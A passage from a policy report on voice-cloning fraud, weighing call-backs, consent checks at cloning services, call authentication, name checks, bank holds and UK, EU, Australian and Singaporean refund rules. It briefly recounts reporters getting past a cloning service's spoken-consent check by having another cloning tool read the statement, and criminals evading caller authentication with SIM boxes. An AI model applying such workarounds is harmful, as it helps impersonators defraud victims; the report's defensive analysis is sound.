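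Other audits found problems with who could change a supplier's details. The City of Jacksonville's *City Accounts Payable Audit* found that the employee who created payments also made most of the changes to suppliers' bank accounts. *Management of Supplier Master Files*, from Western Australia's Office of the Auditor General, tested 2,395 supplier records across ten public bodies and found that more than half of the bodies had weak controls over creating or changing records. These audits are good evidence of poor compliance in the places they covered, but private firms rarely publish their audits, so we can't tell whether they do better.

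No controlled trial cited in this report measures how much money call-backs save. Firms could run one by adapting the fake phishing tests they already give staff. They would send realistic requests for account changes to randomly chosen teams, require half of the teams to log a call-back, and count how many requests would have led to a payment in each half.

There is even less evidence on families. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) staged scam calls with seven pairs of relatives or friends, in which one member of each pair heard the other's cloned voice, apparently from a trusted number. The calls were highly persuasive. Afterwards, participants saw code words as the only immediate defence, but the study didn't test whether code words work.

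Some families adopt code words without official advice. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), an interview study with blind and low-vision people, describes a participant whose family agreed on code words after fake emergency calls reached older adults she knew. That shows the idea appeals to people at risk, but not that they would remember to ask for the word. No study reviewed here measures whether families use code words correctly under stress. To test this fairly, researchers would need to have a few hundred families agree on code words, wait several months, and then stage calls with the families' prior consent. They would need to count how often people asked for the word, how often genuine relatives failed to give it, and how often a fake caller persuaded people to continue without it.

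### What call-backs cost a firm

Weak evidence for a check matters less if the check is cheap. If a firm makes 2,000 account changes a year and each call-back takes five minutes, the calls take about 167 hours a year. At an assumed £30 an hour, they cost £5,000.

The average British CEO fraud in 2025 cost about £28,000, so the calls would pay for themselves if they prevented one about every five and a half years. If staff spent fifteen minutes on each change because suppliers didn't pick up, the calls would cost £15,000 a year and would need to prevent one fraud about every two years.

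Few firms face CEO fraud that often. CEO fraud in Britain cost £5.6 million in 2025, which would pay for this routine at only 1,120 firms. The financial case therefore depends on other frauds that the same calls can stop. Invoice fraud, for example, was nearly twelve times as common as CEO fraud. Preventing a rare, very large loss also helps the case, since one the size of Baltimore's would cover about 200 years of calls.

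A firm could save money by calling only about changes that precede a large payment. If 400 of the 2,000 changes did, the calls would take 33 hours and cost £1,000. But a criminal could send a small invoice first and a large one later, so the firm would also have to call before the first large payment to any account it had not confirmed.

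## Controls in cloning services, phone networks and payment systems

A call-back protects victims only if they make one. Cloning services, phone companies and banks can intervene even when victims suspect nothing, each at a different stage of the fraud.

### Consent checks at cloning services

The first chance to stop the fraud comes when the criminal makes the clone. A cloning service can demand proof that the speaker agreed to the cloning, for example by having the speaker read out a statement. Many services only ask the user to tick a box.

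For a study published in March 2025, researchers at Consumer Reports, an American nonprofit that tests products, tried to clone a colleague's voice on six services using publicly available audio. *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* concludes that four of the six failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The details in the table come from NBC Miami and from *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Senate testimony by the group's technology policy director (Brookman, 2025).

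| Service | Required before cloning | Result | Required to open an account |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Ticked box or similar | Easily cloned | More than a name and email address |
| Lovo, PlayHT, Speechify | Ticked box or similar | Easily cloned | Name, email address or both |
| Resemble AI | Live recording | Accepted a recording played from a computer | More than a name and email address |
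| Descript | Spoken consent statement | "Somewhat effective" | Name, email address or both |

Descript had the only consent check that mostly held up, but it asked customers for little identifying information. NBC Miami adds that a user could still fake the consent statement by first cloning the voice on another service. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone's Voice Without Consent* describes how reporters had already done this in 2024, getting past a similar check at Veed by having a different cloning tool read the required text. Veed's co-founder replied that a criminal who can do this already has a clone and gains nothing by making another. That is a fair point, but it also means that one service's strict checks protect few people while another service with weak checks is available.

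Newer services have the same gap. *Alania-2* (2026), a report on a Turkish speech system, says that its "professional" clones require a live reading that matches the speaker, but that for its instant clones "only the user's statement of consent stands in the way of misuse". *E2E-VGuard* (2025) describes cloning through ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax as requiring only an audio upload.

None of these tests shows how many frauds a consent check prevents. In April 2026 Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs and three other companies for some of the missing numbers. In her letter to ElevenLabs, published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), she asked how many nonconsensual cloning attempts the company caught before it made the clone, and how many only afterwards. According to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026), ElevenLabs responded that it had "a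 comprehensive set of safeguards", including automated and human reviews, and the other three companies didn't immediately comment. The counts would be more useful for judging consent checks than a list of safeguards.

### Blocked voices, watermarks and tracing

ElevenLabs also keeps a list of "no-go voices" that customers may not clone. In tests for the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), ElevenLabs was the only tool that blocked cloning of American and British politicians' voices, but it allowed cloning of major EU politicians' voices. Such a list could make it harder to imitate a defence minister or fake a celebrity's voice in an investment advert. It can't protect private individuals such as Sharon Brightwell's daughter, because no company can list them all.

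Consumer Reports also recommends that cloning services block phrases that are common in scams. That might stop a script about bail money, but in a distress call the cloned voice may only have to say "It's your grandson, I've had an accident," which could also be a line from a radio play. An accomplice posing as a lawyer can then ask for the money in their own voice.

A watermark is a pattern that a cloning service adds to its audio, which people can't hear but matching software can detect. Ordinary detection software relies on traces that synthesis leaves by accident, so a deliberate mark should be easier to identify. A voice without a watermark may come from a person or from a cloning service that doesn't use watermarks. The mark also has to survive phone compression and playback through a loudspeaker, both of which make ordinary detectors less accurate.

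Sun and colleagues still describe watermarking as something developers are exploring. *Alania-2* doesn't watermark its audio yet, although the company labels every response as AI-generated. If the label is only attached to the file, a person who hears the audio over the phone never receives it.

Watermarks and customer records could also help investigators trace a clone to the person who made it. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call with a recorded message in a clone of President Joe Biden's voice. Brookman reports that a political consultant and a magician made it with ElevenLabs, and cites the security company Pindrop's analysis identifying the speech software. According to the Joint Economic Committee letter, the person behind the calls later faced criminal charges and a $6 million fine. A distress call is much harder to trace because it usually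 leaves no recording. Some services also keep little evidence. *Alania-2* deletes uploaded recordings seven days after training, which protects customers' privacy but could remove the sample an investigator needs.

Downloadable models limit the effectiveness of all these measures. A criminal who runs the free Qwen model on his own computer needs no account, and nobody checks his request. If the developer of such a model includes a watermark, the criminal may be able to remove the code that adds it. The developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

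Strict controls at commercial services might still push some criminals towards less convincing tools, since players in Müller and Choong's listening game caught fakes from other systems more often. But many of those systems were old, and a criminal would choose one of the better free models.

People can also protect recordings before posting them. *E2E-VGuard* alters a recording so that cloning software copies the voice badly. In tests on the three commercial services, it reduced the average similarity between clone and speaker from 0.689 to 0.203. But a family would have to treat every clip it posts, because a criminal may need only three seconds of untreated speech.

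### How phone companies sign a call

The next chance to stop the fraud comes when the criminal phones the victim. Tu and colleagues' phone experiment showed that a faked number can make a call more believable. American phone companies have a system called STIR/SHAKEN to make numbers harder to fake. The *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) from the FCC, the US telecoms regulator, explains how it works.

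Suppose a daughter calls her mother from her own phone. The daughter's phone company creates a short record containing her number, the company's name and a grade, signs it with a secret digital key, and sends it with the call. The mother's phone company verifies the record with the matching public key and can then consider it when deciding whether to block or label the call.

The grade, or attestation, shows how much the signing company knows. Grade A means the company knows the customer and knows that the customer has the right to use the number. Grade B means it knows the customer but can't vouch for the number. Grade C means little more than that the call entered the network through that company, as many calls from abroad do.

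Even with an A, the phone company is vouching only for the number, not for who is speaking or why. News reports conflict on which number Brightwell's phone displayed. If it was her daughter's, as WFLA reported, a missing or low attestation could have revealed the fraud. If it was another number, as FOX 13 reported, a caller with a legitimate phone account could have received an A.

### How many calls arrive signed

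TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025* reports that 30.1% of calls arrived with a signature rated A, 3.3% with a B and 8.3% with a C, so about 58% were unsigned. TransNexus sells call-authentication software, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use its products.

Phone companies signed 85% of the traffic between the largest carriers in 2025, but only 17.5% of the traffic between smaller ones. BriefGlance's *Robocall Mitigation Gap Widens Between US Telecom Giants and Smaller Carriers* cites these figures from TNS, another supplier. TNS says that smaller carriers face "a fundamentally different financial calculus" when they decide whether to modernise.

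STIR/SHAKEN works only on networks that carry calls as internet data, so a call that passes through older equipment can lose its signature. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from November 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some providers deliberately route calls through such equipment to hide that they signed them. Criminals also use SIM boxes, devices that hold many SIM cards and can make internet calls look like ordinary mobile calls. According to BriefGlance, these calls can then receive an attestation they shouldn't have.

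The FCC's proposals suggest that these gaps remained in 2026. The agency considers the system effective when phone companies implement it properly, but says that not all of them do. Its May 2026 proposal would require phone companies to investigate the providers that send them traffic and to block unsigned internet calls at every point along the route, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

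In another set of proposals, from October 2025, the FCC wants phones to show which calls come from abroad and to display a verified name when the number is unlikely to be fake. It also proposes to ban calls from abroad that falsely display American numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *Bye-Bye Robocalls?*. British networks already block many foreign calls that show a British landline number. Calls that show a British mobile number are harder to block correctly, because people travelling abroad also call home from their own numbers. The network has to check whether the phone is roaming before it blocks the call.

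Robocall volumes give only a rough idea of whether these controls work. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025) reports 44.5 billion robocalls in the first ten months of 2025, just under 2% more than a year earlier, although October's total was nearly 24% lower than in October 2024. These figures don't measure fraud losses, and a call in which a criminal phones and talks to a victim personally isn't a robocall.

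Controls in phone networks also can't stop most authorised payment fraud. UK Finance says that 66% of it begins online and 17% begins with a call or text. Calls through apps such as WhatsApp bypass caller ID authentication.

### Checking the name on the account

Banks traditionally send a transfer to whoever holds the account number, even if the payer typed someone else's name. With confirmation of payee, the payer's bank asks the receiving bank whether the name and account number belong together before the money leaves. The payer sees whether the two match, nearly match or don't match, and can usually pay whatever the result.

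The check works best when the victim is trying to pay a genuine person or business and the criminal has substituted his own account, but it does little when the victim trusts the criminal himself.

| Fraud | Name the victim enters | Holder of the account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice with changed bank details | Her usual builder | A stranger | No match |
| Fake chief executive orders payment to a real supplier | The supplier | A stranger | No match |
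| Fake bank employee offers a "safe account" | Her own name | A stranger | No match |
| Fake investment firm | The fake firm | A company with that name | Match |
| Distress call with a request for bail | The supposed lawyer | A person with that name | Match |

The last row matters most for cloned voices. The grandmother knows her grandson's name but has never heard of his lawyer, so the criminal can give her the real account holder's name as the lawyer's. He can do the same in some of the other frauds if he has a good story, for example that the supplier is using a new payment agent. A convincing clone makes such a story easier to believe.

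Dutch banks began to introduce name checks in 2017, and Britain's largest banking groups followed in 2020. British data don't allow a reliable before-and-after comparison because, as UK Finance notes, comparable figures for authorised fraud start only in 2020. The best evidence is that invoice fraud, where the check should help most, has shrunk since 2021, while losses to investment fraud have grown. But banks introduced other controls in the same years, so the data can't show how much of the decline came from name checks.

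Fraudsters can get around a national name-checking scheme by using foreign accounts. The EU has reduced this problem since October 2025 by requiring banks in the euro area to check names on euro transfers, including those to other participating countries. The rule also offers a chance to measure how well name checks work. Dutch customers already had a check for domestic payments, and EU countries outside the euro have until July 2027 to introduce one. If invoice fraud now falls faster in euro countries where the check is new than in the Netherlands or the non-euro countries, that would be much better evidence that the checks work than the British series.

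### Warnings, delays and holds

A bank can also warn a customer before she makes a payment, for example by asking whether someone has phoned and told her to move money. A fraudster can tell her in advance that the warning is routine, or stay on the line and tell her which answers to give.

Under a British scheme called Scams Signal, mobile networks send banks real-time data that can help them spot a customer who is on a suspicious call while making a transfer. The signal doesn't depend on how the caller sounds. UK Finance presents the scheme as a success but doesn't say how much money it has saved. A criminal could avoid detection by using an internet call or telling the victim to hang up before paying.

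A personal warning from an investigator seems to work better than a message on a screen, at least in investment fraud. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people it had identified as victims of cryptocurrency investment scams, 78% of whom didn't know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates that the contacts saved them $225.9 million, or about $60,000 each. That figure depends on a guess about what they would otherwise have paid, but one man was about to withdraw $750,000 from his retirement savings, and another victim was about to sell her house.

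Delaying payments works better against fake distress calls than against investment scams, because victims of distress calls usually discover the lie within hours. If the payment firm had held Deborah Del Mastro's transfers overnight, she could probably have cancelled them, because she reached her daughter the same day. An overnight hold does little against an investment scam that has lasted for weeks. Holds also annoy genuine customers. If one in 1,000 first payments to a new account is fraudulent, a bank that delays all of them holds up 999 honest payments for each fraud, so it makes sense to hold only the suspicious ones.

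Singapore has gone further to protect victims who refuse to believe a warning. Since July 2025, its police have been able to order banks to restrict the account of someone they believe is about to send money to a scammer. An order initially lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. It works however convincing the voice is, because it restricts the victim's ability to pay. But the police have to learn of the fraud in time, and the victim may still have cash at home or a friend willing to lend. The orders also let the state stop adults from spending their own money, so a mistaken order does serious harm. Judging the orders would require knowing how many of the people affected were really dealing with a scammer, and how many paid by another route or after the order ended.

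### Trained staff in bank branches

Many victims of distress calls pay in cash, which name checks don't cover. The employee at the counter is often the bank's best chance to stop the withdrawal. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff learn to recognise signs of fraud and call the police, who can come to the branch.

According to UK Finance, the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and 136 arrests in 2025, and stopped criminals from taking £58.8 million. That is about £4,900 per call, and roughly a tenth of what Britons lost to authorised payment fraud that year. The police made one arrest for every 88 calls, compared with one for every 49 over the scheme's history.

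The £58.8 million probably overstates the money saved. Some customers would have changed their minds anyway, and others may have paid later by another route. The total also includes frauds that don't involve phone calls. In UK Finance's own example, two customers who had already paid roofers £16,000 came back to the branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside.

Customers who think they recognize a relative's voice may not believe a teller's warning, even when it is correct. Brookman quotes a Consumer Reports member in New York whose supposed grandson called about a car accident and asked for $5,000. The teller warned of a scam, but the customer was "sure it was my grandson's voice" and didn't believe her. Nobody established that the voice was synthetic, and it is unclear from the quotation whether the customer paid. But the case shows why the protocol involves the police instead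 of relying on the teller to persuade the customer.

Criminals also tell victims to lie about what the money is for, or to hand over cash or precious metals instead. In 2025, the FBI received about 725 complaints of scams that used couriers to collect these, with reported losses of $311.8 million, or about $430,000 per complaint. Branch staff could still stop some of these frauds when the victim withdraws cash or pays a gold dealer, but the bank has no control over the money after that.

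### Freezing the money afterwards

After a transfer goes through, the receiving bank may still be able to freeze the money. In the United States, the FBI's Recovery Asset Team coordinates these freezes. When a victim files a complaint with the transaction details, the team asks the receiving bank to hold the funds. If the money has already moved to a second bank, the team can follow it there. For transfers abroad, the team works with the US Treasury's financial crimes unit and with police in other countries.

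The FBI reports that the team handled 3,900 incidents in 2025, in which criminals tried to steal $1.164 billion. Banks froze $679 million of it, or 58%. The frozen amount is stronger evidence than an estimate of prevented fraud, because the money had already left the victims' accounts and banks can count what they froze. Frozen money still has to be returned to the victim.

In one case in August 2025, people buying a home wired over $449,000 to a criminal posing as their lawyers. The buyers told their bank, and their real lawyers tried and failed to reach the receiving bank. After the buyers filed a complaint with the FBI, the team contacted the receiving bank, which confirmed that it was holding the full amount.

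A freeze can also protect later victims. In March 2025 the team had a bank freeze an account that had received over $1.3 million from an older property buyer in Missouri. The next month, a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank recognised the account and alerted the sender's bank, which recalled the payment.

The 58% rate doesn't apply to fraud in general. The team handled only about 0.4% of complaints to the FBI, and the frozen money equals 3.3% of all reported losses. The average theft in its cases was nearly $300,000, and the team traditionally dealt mostly with business email compromise. People aged 60 and over reported 37% of all losses to the FBI but accounted for less than 6% of the money in the team's cases. Banks froze 50% of the money in these older victims' cases.

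Whether stolen money can be stopped depends largely on speed. Criminals who take over an account may send 50 or more payments to different accounts at the same time, which makes the payments harder to stop. The criminals can also convert the money to cryptocurrency or withdraw it as cash. A distress-call victim often discovers the fraud on the same day, early enough for the money to be frozen if she paid by transfer, but someone who has put money into a fake trading platform may not find out for months.

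### Which controls depend on the voice

A better voice clone weakens a control mainly when the victim can override that control. The evidence ratings in the table reflect how directly the evidence shows that a control saves money.

| Control | Evidence that it saves money | Effect of a better clone |
|---|---|---|
| Consent checks and blocked voices | Very weak: tests show ways round them, not frauds prevented | None on the check, but good free models make it easy to avoid |
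| Watermarks | Very weak: no fraud data | None if the mark survives the call |
| Caller ID authentication | Weak: coverage is known, its effect on losses isn't | None |
| Name checks | Moderate for redirected payments, weak for distress calls | Victim more likely to ignore a mismatch |
| Warnings | Moderate for personal contact by the FBI, weak for messages on a screen | Victim more likely to dismiss them |
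| Delays and holds | Weak: individual cases only | Small, because the real relative can still turn up |
| Singapore's orders | Weak: no loss figures | None once the police act |
| Branch staff and police | Moderate: individual interventions, but uncertain savings | Victim more likely to insist or lie |
| Freezing funds | Strong for the cases the team takes on | None once someone reports the fraud |

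Controls at cloning services are the only ones in the table aimed specifically at synthetic voices, so, like detectors, they can prevent at most the losses that cloning adds. Payment controls can also stop human impersonators, so banks have reason to invest in them even if cloning has added little to losses. For a company that pays by bank transfer, name checks and a fast report to the bank are the best-supported of these measures. They help much less when a grandmother withdraws $9,000 for a courier, because the teller may be the only person who can stop the payment.

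## Reimbursement and liability rules

A bank that must cover the loss when a customer pays a fraudster has a reason to spend money on name checks, payment holds and trained staff. If the customer bears the loss, the bank mainly risks its reputation. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund victims of authorised payment fraud.

### The case for making banks pay

A common principle in the economics of law puts a loss on whoever can prevent it at the lowest cost. The victim of a fake distress call could check it at no cost by calling the relative, but she may be too frightened to think of it. If she has never heard of the scam, the prospect of bearing the loss can't make her more careful beforehand. Her bank handles many such payments and can learn which ones look suspicious, and the bank that holds the criminal's account can notice when strangers start sending money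 to it.

The argument has four standard objections. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Fighting authorised push payment fraud* (2023) reports that many firms responding to the regulator's consultation said customers would take less care if they expected a refund, a problem known as moral hazard. Some people might invent frauds to claim the money. Banks might block or delay legitimate payments to protect themselves. A rule that makes only banks pay gives social media and phone companies no new reason to keep criminals away from their users.

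### What the British rule covers

Britain's reimbursement rule took effect on 7 October 2024. It covers transfers between British accounts through Faster Payments, which handles most ordinary transfers, and CHAPS, which handles large ones (Payment Systems Regulator, *APP scams reimbursement requirement*, 2025). Individuals, charities and very small businesses can claim. The method of deception doesn't matter, so a customer deceived by a cloned voice has the same right to claim as one deceived by a text message.

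The victim's bank decides the claim and normally has five business days to pay. It can pause this period while it waits for information, but must close the claim within 35 business days. It can then recover half of the refund from the firm that received the money. The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim. The regulator first planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after industry pressure, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. The bank may deduct up to £100 from each refund and can reject a claim made more than 13 months after the last payment.

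A bank can also refuse to pay if the customer took part in the fraud or acted with gross negligence, which the regulator describes as a "significant degree of carelessness". The bank has to prove this. It can cite evidence that the customer ignored a specific warning, was slow to report the fraud, or refused to answer reasonable questions or agree to a police report. Neither the negligence exception nor the £100 deduction applies if the customer was vulnerable to the scam.

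A convincing clone makes negligence harder to prove, because believing a familiar voice is hardly careless. The victim could still lose her refund if the clone made her so certain that she ignored a specific warning from her bank.

The rule does not cover foreign transfers, disputes with genuine traders or payments to an account the customer controls, including one at a cryptocurrency exchange. A Payment Systems Regulator information sheet also lists cash and cheques as exclusions. Suppose the grandmother in the earlier example lived in Britain and lost £9,000 in cash and £6,000 by transfer. If her bank deducted the £100, she would get back £5,900, or 39% of her loss, and the two banks would each pay £2,950. If she had given the courier all £15,000 in cash, she would get nothing back.

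The rule also doesn't protect companies above the size limit. Employees who follow instructions from someone impersonating their chief executive usually work for such companies, so the rule covers few of the frauds in which imitating a particular voice helps most.

### How much victims get back

In the first year, firms refunded £173 million, or 88% of the money that victims lost to scams covered by the rule, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *2024 APP scam performance data* (2026). The 88% is a share of money, although The Paypers reports it as a share of eligible claims. The Payment Systems Regulator's online data (2026) show that the rate was still 88% after 18 months, when refunds had reached £316 million. By then, customers had made 438,300 claims, and firms had judged 301,500 of them reimbursable. The 88% therefore excludes nearly a third of claims. Some of those were disputes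 with genuine traders, but others were frauds that the rule doesn't cover.

Broader measures give lower rates. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned from the consultancy Frontier Economics, includes many payments outside the rule. UK Finance's figures are broader still and also count money recovered from the criminal's account.

| Measure | Share returned to victims |
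|---|---|
| Regulator: claims that firms judged reimbursable, first 18 months | 88% |
| Frontier Economics: all confirmed scams through Faster Payments, 2025 | 65% |
| UK Finance: all authorised fraud against personal accounts, 2025 | 64% |
| UK Finance: all authorised fraud, including businesses, 2025 | 61% |
| UK Finance: CEO fraud, 2025 | 20% |

Estimates of the rule's effect on refunds differ by source. Frontier Economics found that the refund rate rose from 54% to 65%. In UK Finance's data, however, personal customers got back 68% of their losses in 2023, before the rule, and 64% in 2025. The rate fell partly because investment fraud grew, and its victims recover less. Excluding investment fraud, the rate rose slightly, from 72% to 74%. People who paid fake bank staff or police officers recovered 82% in 2023 and 80% in 2025, so the rule made little difference to them on average.

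The sources may differ because they include different firms. Before the rule, most large banks had signed a voluntary code, and Frontier Economics reports that they refunded 68% of losses in 2023. Other firms, excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee, refunded 17%. Several firms outside the code have since raised their refund rates by 17 to 27 percentage points. If few of these firms report to UK Finance, its figures would leave out much of the improvement.

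A victim's chance of a refund still depends on the bank. Refund rates in the review ranged from 21% to 94%, though differences in record-keeping explain some of this. One firm rejected over a quarter of claims for lack of care, while others rejected none on that ground. Firms classed from 2% to 38% of claimants as vulnerable. In the first three months, 14% of claims came from vulnerable customers, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *The story so far*.

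The 13-month limit is a particular problem for people who respond to an investment advert that uses a celebrity's cloned voice. Frontier Economics cites a claims company's data suggesting that victims take as long as 18 months on average to report investment scams, so many could miss the deadline. The Payment Systems Regulator is considering whether to change the limit (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026). It plans to consult on wider changes in December 2026 and publish a decision in May 2027.

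### Whether the rule reduced fraud

UK Finance reports that losses to authorised fraud rose by 19% in 2025. Frontier Economics estimates that losses were 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. Both can be right because they count different things. UK Finance dates a fraud by when the bank closed the claim, so its 2025 figures include many older frauds. It also includes foreign transfers and larger businesses. Frontier Economics dates a fraud by when the customer paid and, to compare periods fairly, counts only frauds that victims reported within six months.

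UK Finance (2026) replied that this method undercounts investment and romance scams, which victims often discover late. Frontier Economics agrees that it can't yet judge those scams. This undercounting matters less for distress calls, since most victims discover the fraud within hours.

It is much less clear that the rule caused the fall. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the policy. Frontier Economics says only that the rule was at least partly responsible. Its best evidence is that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been worst. The five firms whose accounts had received the most fraud for their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

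Some of that pattern would appear without any rule, because firms with unusually high or low fraud in one period tend to be closer to the average in the next. That could explain why the amount of fraud sent from one of the lowest-rate firms rose by 64% relative to its payments. But chance alone is unlikely to produce cuts as large as 94%, and the interviews also suggest that the rule had an effect. A firm that hadn't signed the voluntary code called the rule "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls.

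The timing of the fall in losses casts doubt on a large effect from the rule. Losses were already down 18% in the first half of 2024, according to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP Scam Performance Data Released by PSR* (2026). If that series is comparable with the review's, most of the fall came before the rule took effect. Frontier Economics would argue that firms prepared early because the regulator settled the rule's terms in December 2023, which could explain the fall in 2024 but not why impersonation fraud had been falling since 2021. Cases involving fake bank staff or police fell by 37% in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, so the decline didn't speed up once firms had to pay.

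The rule also strengthened some firms' incentives to prevent fraud but weakened others', which limits its overall effect. Firms that held criminals' accounts had generally paid nothing and now pay half, so they have a strong new reason to act. But a bank that already refunded its customers in full now bears only half the cost of each fraud. Splitting the loss can also discourage useful spending. If a control costs £60 and prevents £100 of fraud, neither bank has a financial reason to buy it alone, because each would save only £50.

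Criminals may have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Between 2023 and 2025, personal customers' losses through foreign transfers rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. But the cryptocurrency losses had been growing since the spring of 2023, before firms knew the rule's final terms. This table starts with the review's calculation and adds the regulator's earlier estimate of what delayed payments would cost customers.

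| Yearly effect | £ million |
|---|---|
| Fall in measured fraud | +73 |
| Firms' extra spending on prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net** | **+17 to +29** |
| Assumed fall in frauds that victims haven't yet reported | +18 |
| Growth in fraud through foreign transfers, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net** | **−4 to +8** |
| Delayed payments and other inconvenience to customers | −6 to −25 |
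| **Net** | **−29 to +2** |

The last line uses a pessimistic assumption about displacement, but it also attributes the whole £73 million to the rule. It leaves out any growth in fraud that the rule prevented and the distress it spared people. Frontier Economics estimates that 29,600 fewer people a year suffer lasting emotional harm. The rule may do little better than break even financially, so the case for it depends heavily on how much one values preventing that harm and moving losses away from individuals.

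### What a fair test would compare

Frontier Economics had no unaffected firms to use as a comparison, because the rule reached the whole market on the same day. Researchers could instead compare firms according to how much the rule changed their liability:

Effect = change in fraud at firms that rarely gave refunds before − change at firms that usually did

Researchers would need several years of earlier data to check that fraud at the two groups of firms had been moving in the same way. They should choose the groups by past refunds, not past fraud rates, so that firms with one unusually bad year don't distort the result. They would have to date each fraud by when the payment was made and allow at least two years for late reports to arrive. Total losses should include what the same customers lost through foreign transfers, cryptocurrency, cards and cash.

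Even this test could exaggerate the effect if criminals moved from firms that had tightened their controls to firms that hadn't, because fraud would rise in the comparison group without falling overall. The test would have been stronger if the regulator had staggered the start dates, for example by drawing lots to decide which small firms had to comply first. It could still do this with the changes it decides on in 2027.

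None of these tests would isolate cloned voices unless banks also recorded whether the caller had posed as a relative.

### Careless customers and false claims

The regulator and the consumer group Which? both say there is no evidence that customers have become careless. Which? says this in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, in response to the banks' warnings. The regulator notes that firms reject only 3% of claims for lack of care. That is weak evidence, because firms told Frontier Economics that they find it hard to reject claims on this ground even when they think a customer was careless.

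A better reason to doubt that the rule has made people careless is that only 24% of consumers had heard of it in a January 2025 survey. The effect could still appear if most people learn that they can get their money back.

Purchase scams are a good place to look for moral hazard, because someone buying a suspiciously cheap phone may well consider whether a refund is possible. According to UK Finance, victims of these scams got back 62% of their losses in 2024 and 78% in 2025. Cases rose by 34% in 2023, 7% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. Growth slowed slightly as refunds became more generous, which is the opposite of what moral hazard would cause, though other changes could have hidden a small effect.

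Moral hazard is least plausible in a distress call. A grandmother who thinks her grandson is in jail is unlikely to be thinking about refund rules, and a £100 deduction from her refund won't make her check the caller's story.

False claims also seem rare, though firms may miss many of them. Firms rejected claims worth 0.5% of the total because the customer had committed the fraud, and a few firms suspect more such cases than they can prove. Cloned voices make false claims easier to invent, since a customer can describe a call that nobody recorded. But the customer would still need an accomplice's account to receive the money, and the bank holding that account can investigate its owner.

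### Whether platforms and phone companies should pay

Banks complain that they are the only firms that have to refund victims, while other companies profit from fraud on their services. UK Finance supports this by pointing out that most cases of authorised fraud begin online. By value, however, 32% of losses began online and 28% began with a call or text, so the argument for making phone companies contribute to refunds is nearly as strong as the one for social media companies, and it is stronger for distress calls.

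Technology companies have generally preferred sharing information with banks to being liable for fraud losses. They argue that they can't see the payment and that liability would push them to monitor everything their users post. UK Finance has some evidence that sharing information helps. In a trial with one large platform, intelligence from banks increased the detection of fraudulent adverts by 30%. But a platform that earns money from adverts and pays for none of the fraud has a weak incentive to keep improving detection.

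Which? wants both sides to do more. It sees the review as proof that financial incentives work on banks, and complains that enforcement of British rules on fraudulent advertising won't begin until at least 2027. The regulator plans to publish data on the platforms that fraudsters use most. That would put public pressure on the platforms, but when a similar policy was applied to banks, Frontier Economics found no evidence that publishing each bank's fraud figures led directly to major changes in how banks or customers behaved.

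### Who pays in other countries

The European Union's rules are stricter than Britain's on platforms but weaker on refunds. Under a deal from November 2025, a bank must refund the full amount when a criminal posing as its employee tricks a customer into paying, provided the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. A platform that was told about the fraudulent content and did not remove it must repay the bank (European Parliament, *Payment services deal*). Large platforms may show financial services adverts only from authorised firms (Council of the EU, 2025), which could keep out some investment adverts with cloned celebrity voices.

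A European customer who pays a scammer using a relative's cloned voice won't have the same right to a refund as one deceived by a caller posing as her bank. She may still have a claim if her bank failed to carry out a required check. PwC Legal's *EU's new payments framework* (2026) lists fraud monitoring for both payer and recipient among the new duties.

These rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's economic committee approved them in May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). In *RegRally Insights* (2026), Ecovis expects them to apply about 21 months after official publication, which means early 2028 at the earliest.

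Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, penalizes firms for poor prevention but doesn't guarantee refunds. It allows fines of more than A$50 million and lets the government impose duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms. Victims can get compensation if a firm broke its duties. Consumer groups wanted automatic refunds, as in Britain, because victims can't easily find out what a bank or platform failed to do. Banks replied that guaranteed refunds would attract criminals, but figures from the first year of Britain's refund rule don't support that prediction.

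Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework has applied since December 2024 to phishing scams, in which a victim types her login details into a fake website and the criminal then takes the money. The bank pays if it failed in its duties, such as sending alerts. If the bank met its duties but the phone company failed to block a fraudulent text, the phone company pays. If both met their duties, the victim bears the loss. The framework excludes payments the victim made herself, including those in investment and romance scams, and cases in which she gave her details to the criminal over the phone.

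The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects US consumers against unauthorised transfers. A bank generally has to refund a customer if a criminal clones her voice, gets past the bank's voice login and transfers her money, but not if he clones her grandson's voice and tricks her into sending the money herself. Since 2023, banks in the payment network Zelle have refunded some victims of impersonation under the network's own rules. A 2024 bill in Congress, the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, would have made the sender's and recipient's banks share the loss when a criminal tricks a customer into paying, but it lapsed when that Congress ended.

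| Place | A cloned relative persuades the customer to pay | A fake bank employee persuades the customer to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | The two payment firms, up to £85,000 | The two payment firms, up to £85,000 |
| EU, once the new rules apply | The customer, unless her bank failed in a required check | The bank |
| Australia | The customer, unless a firm broke its duties | The customer, unless a firm broke its duties |
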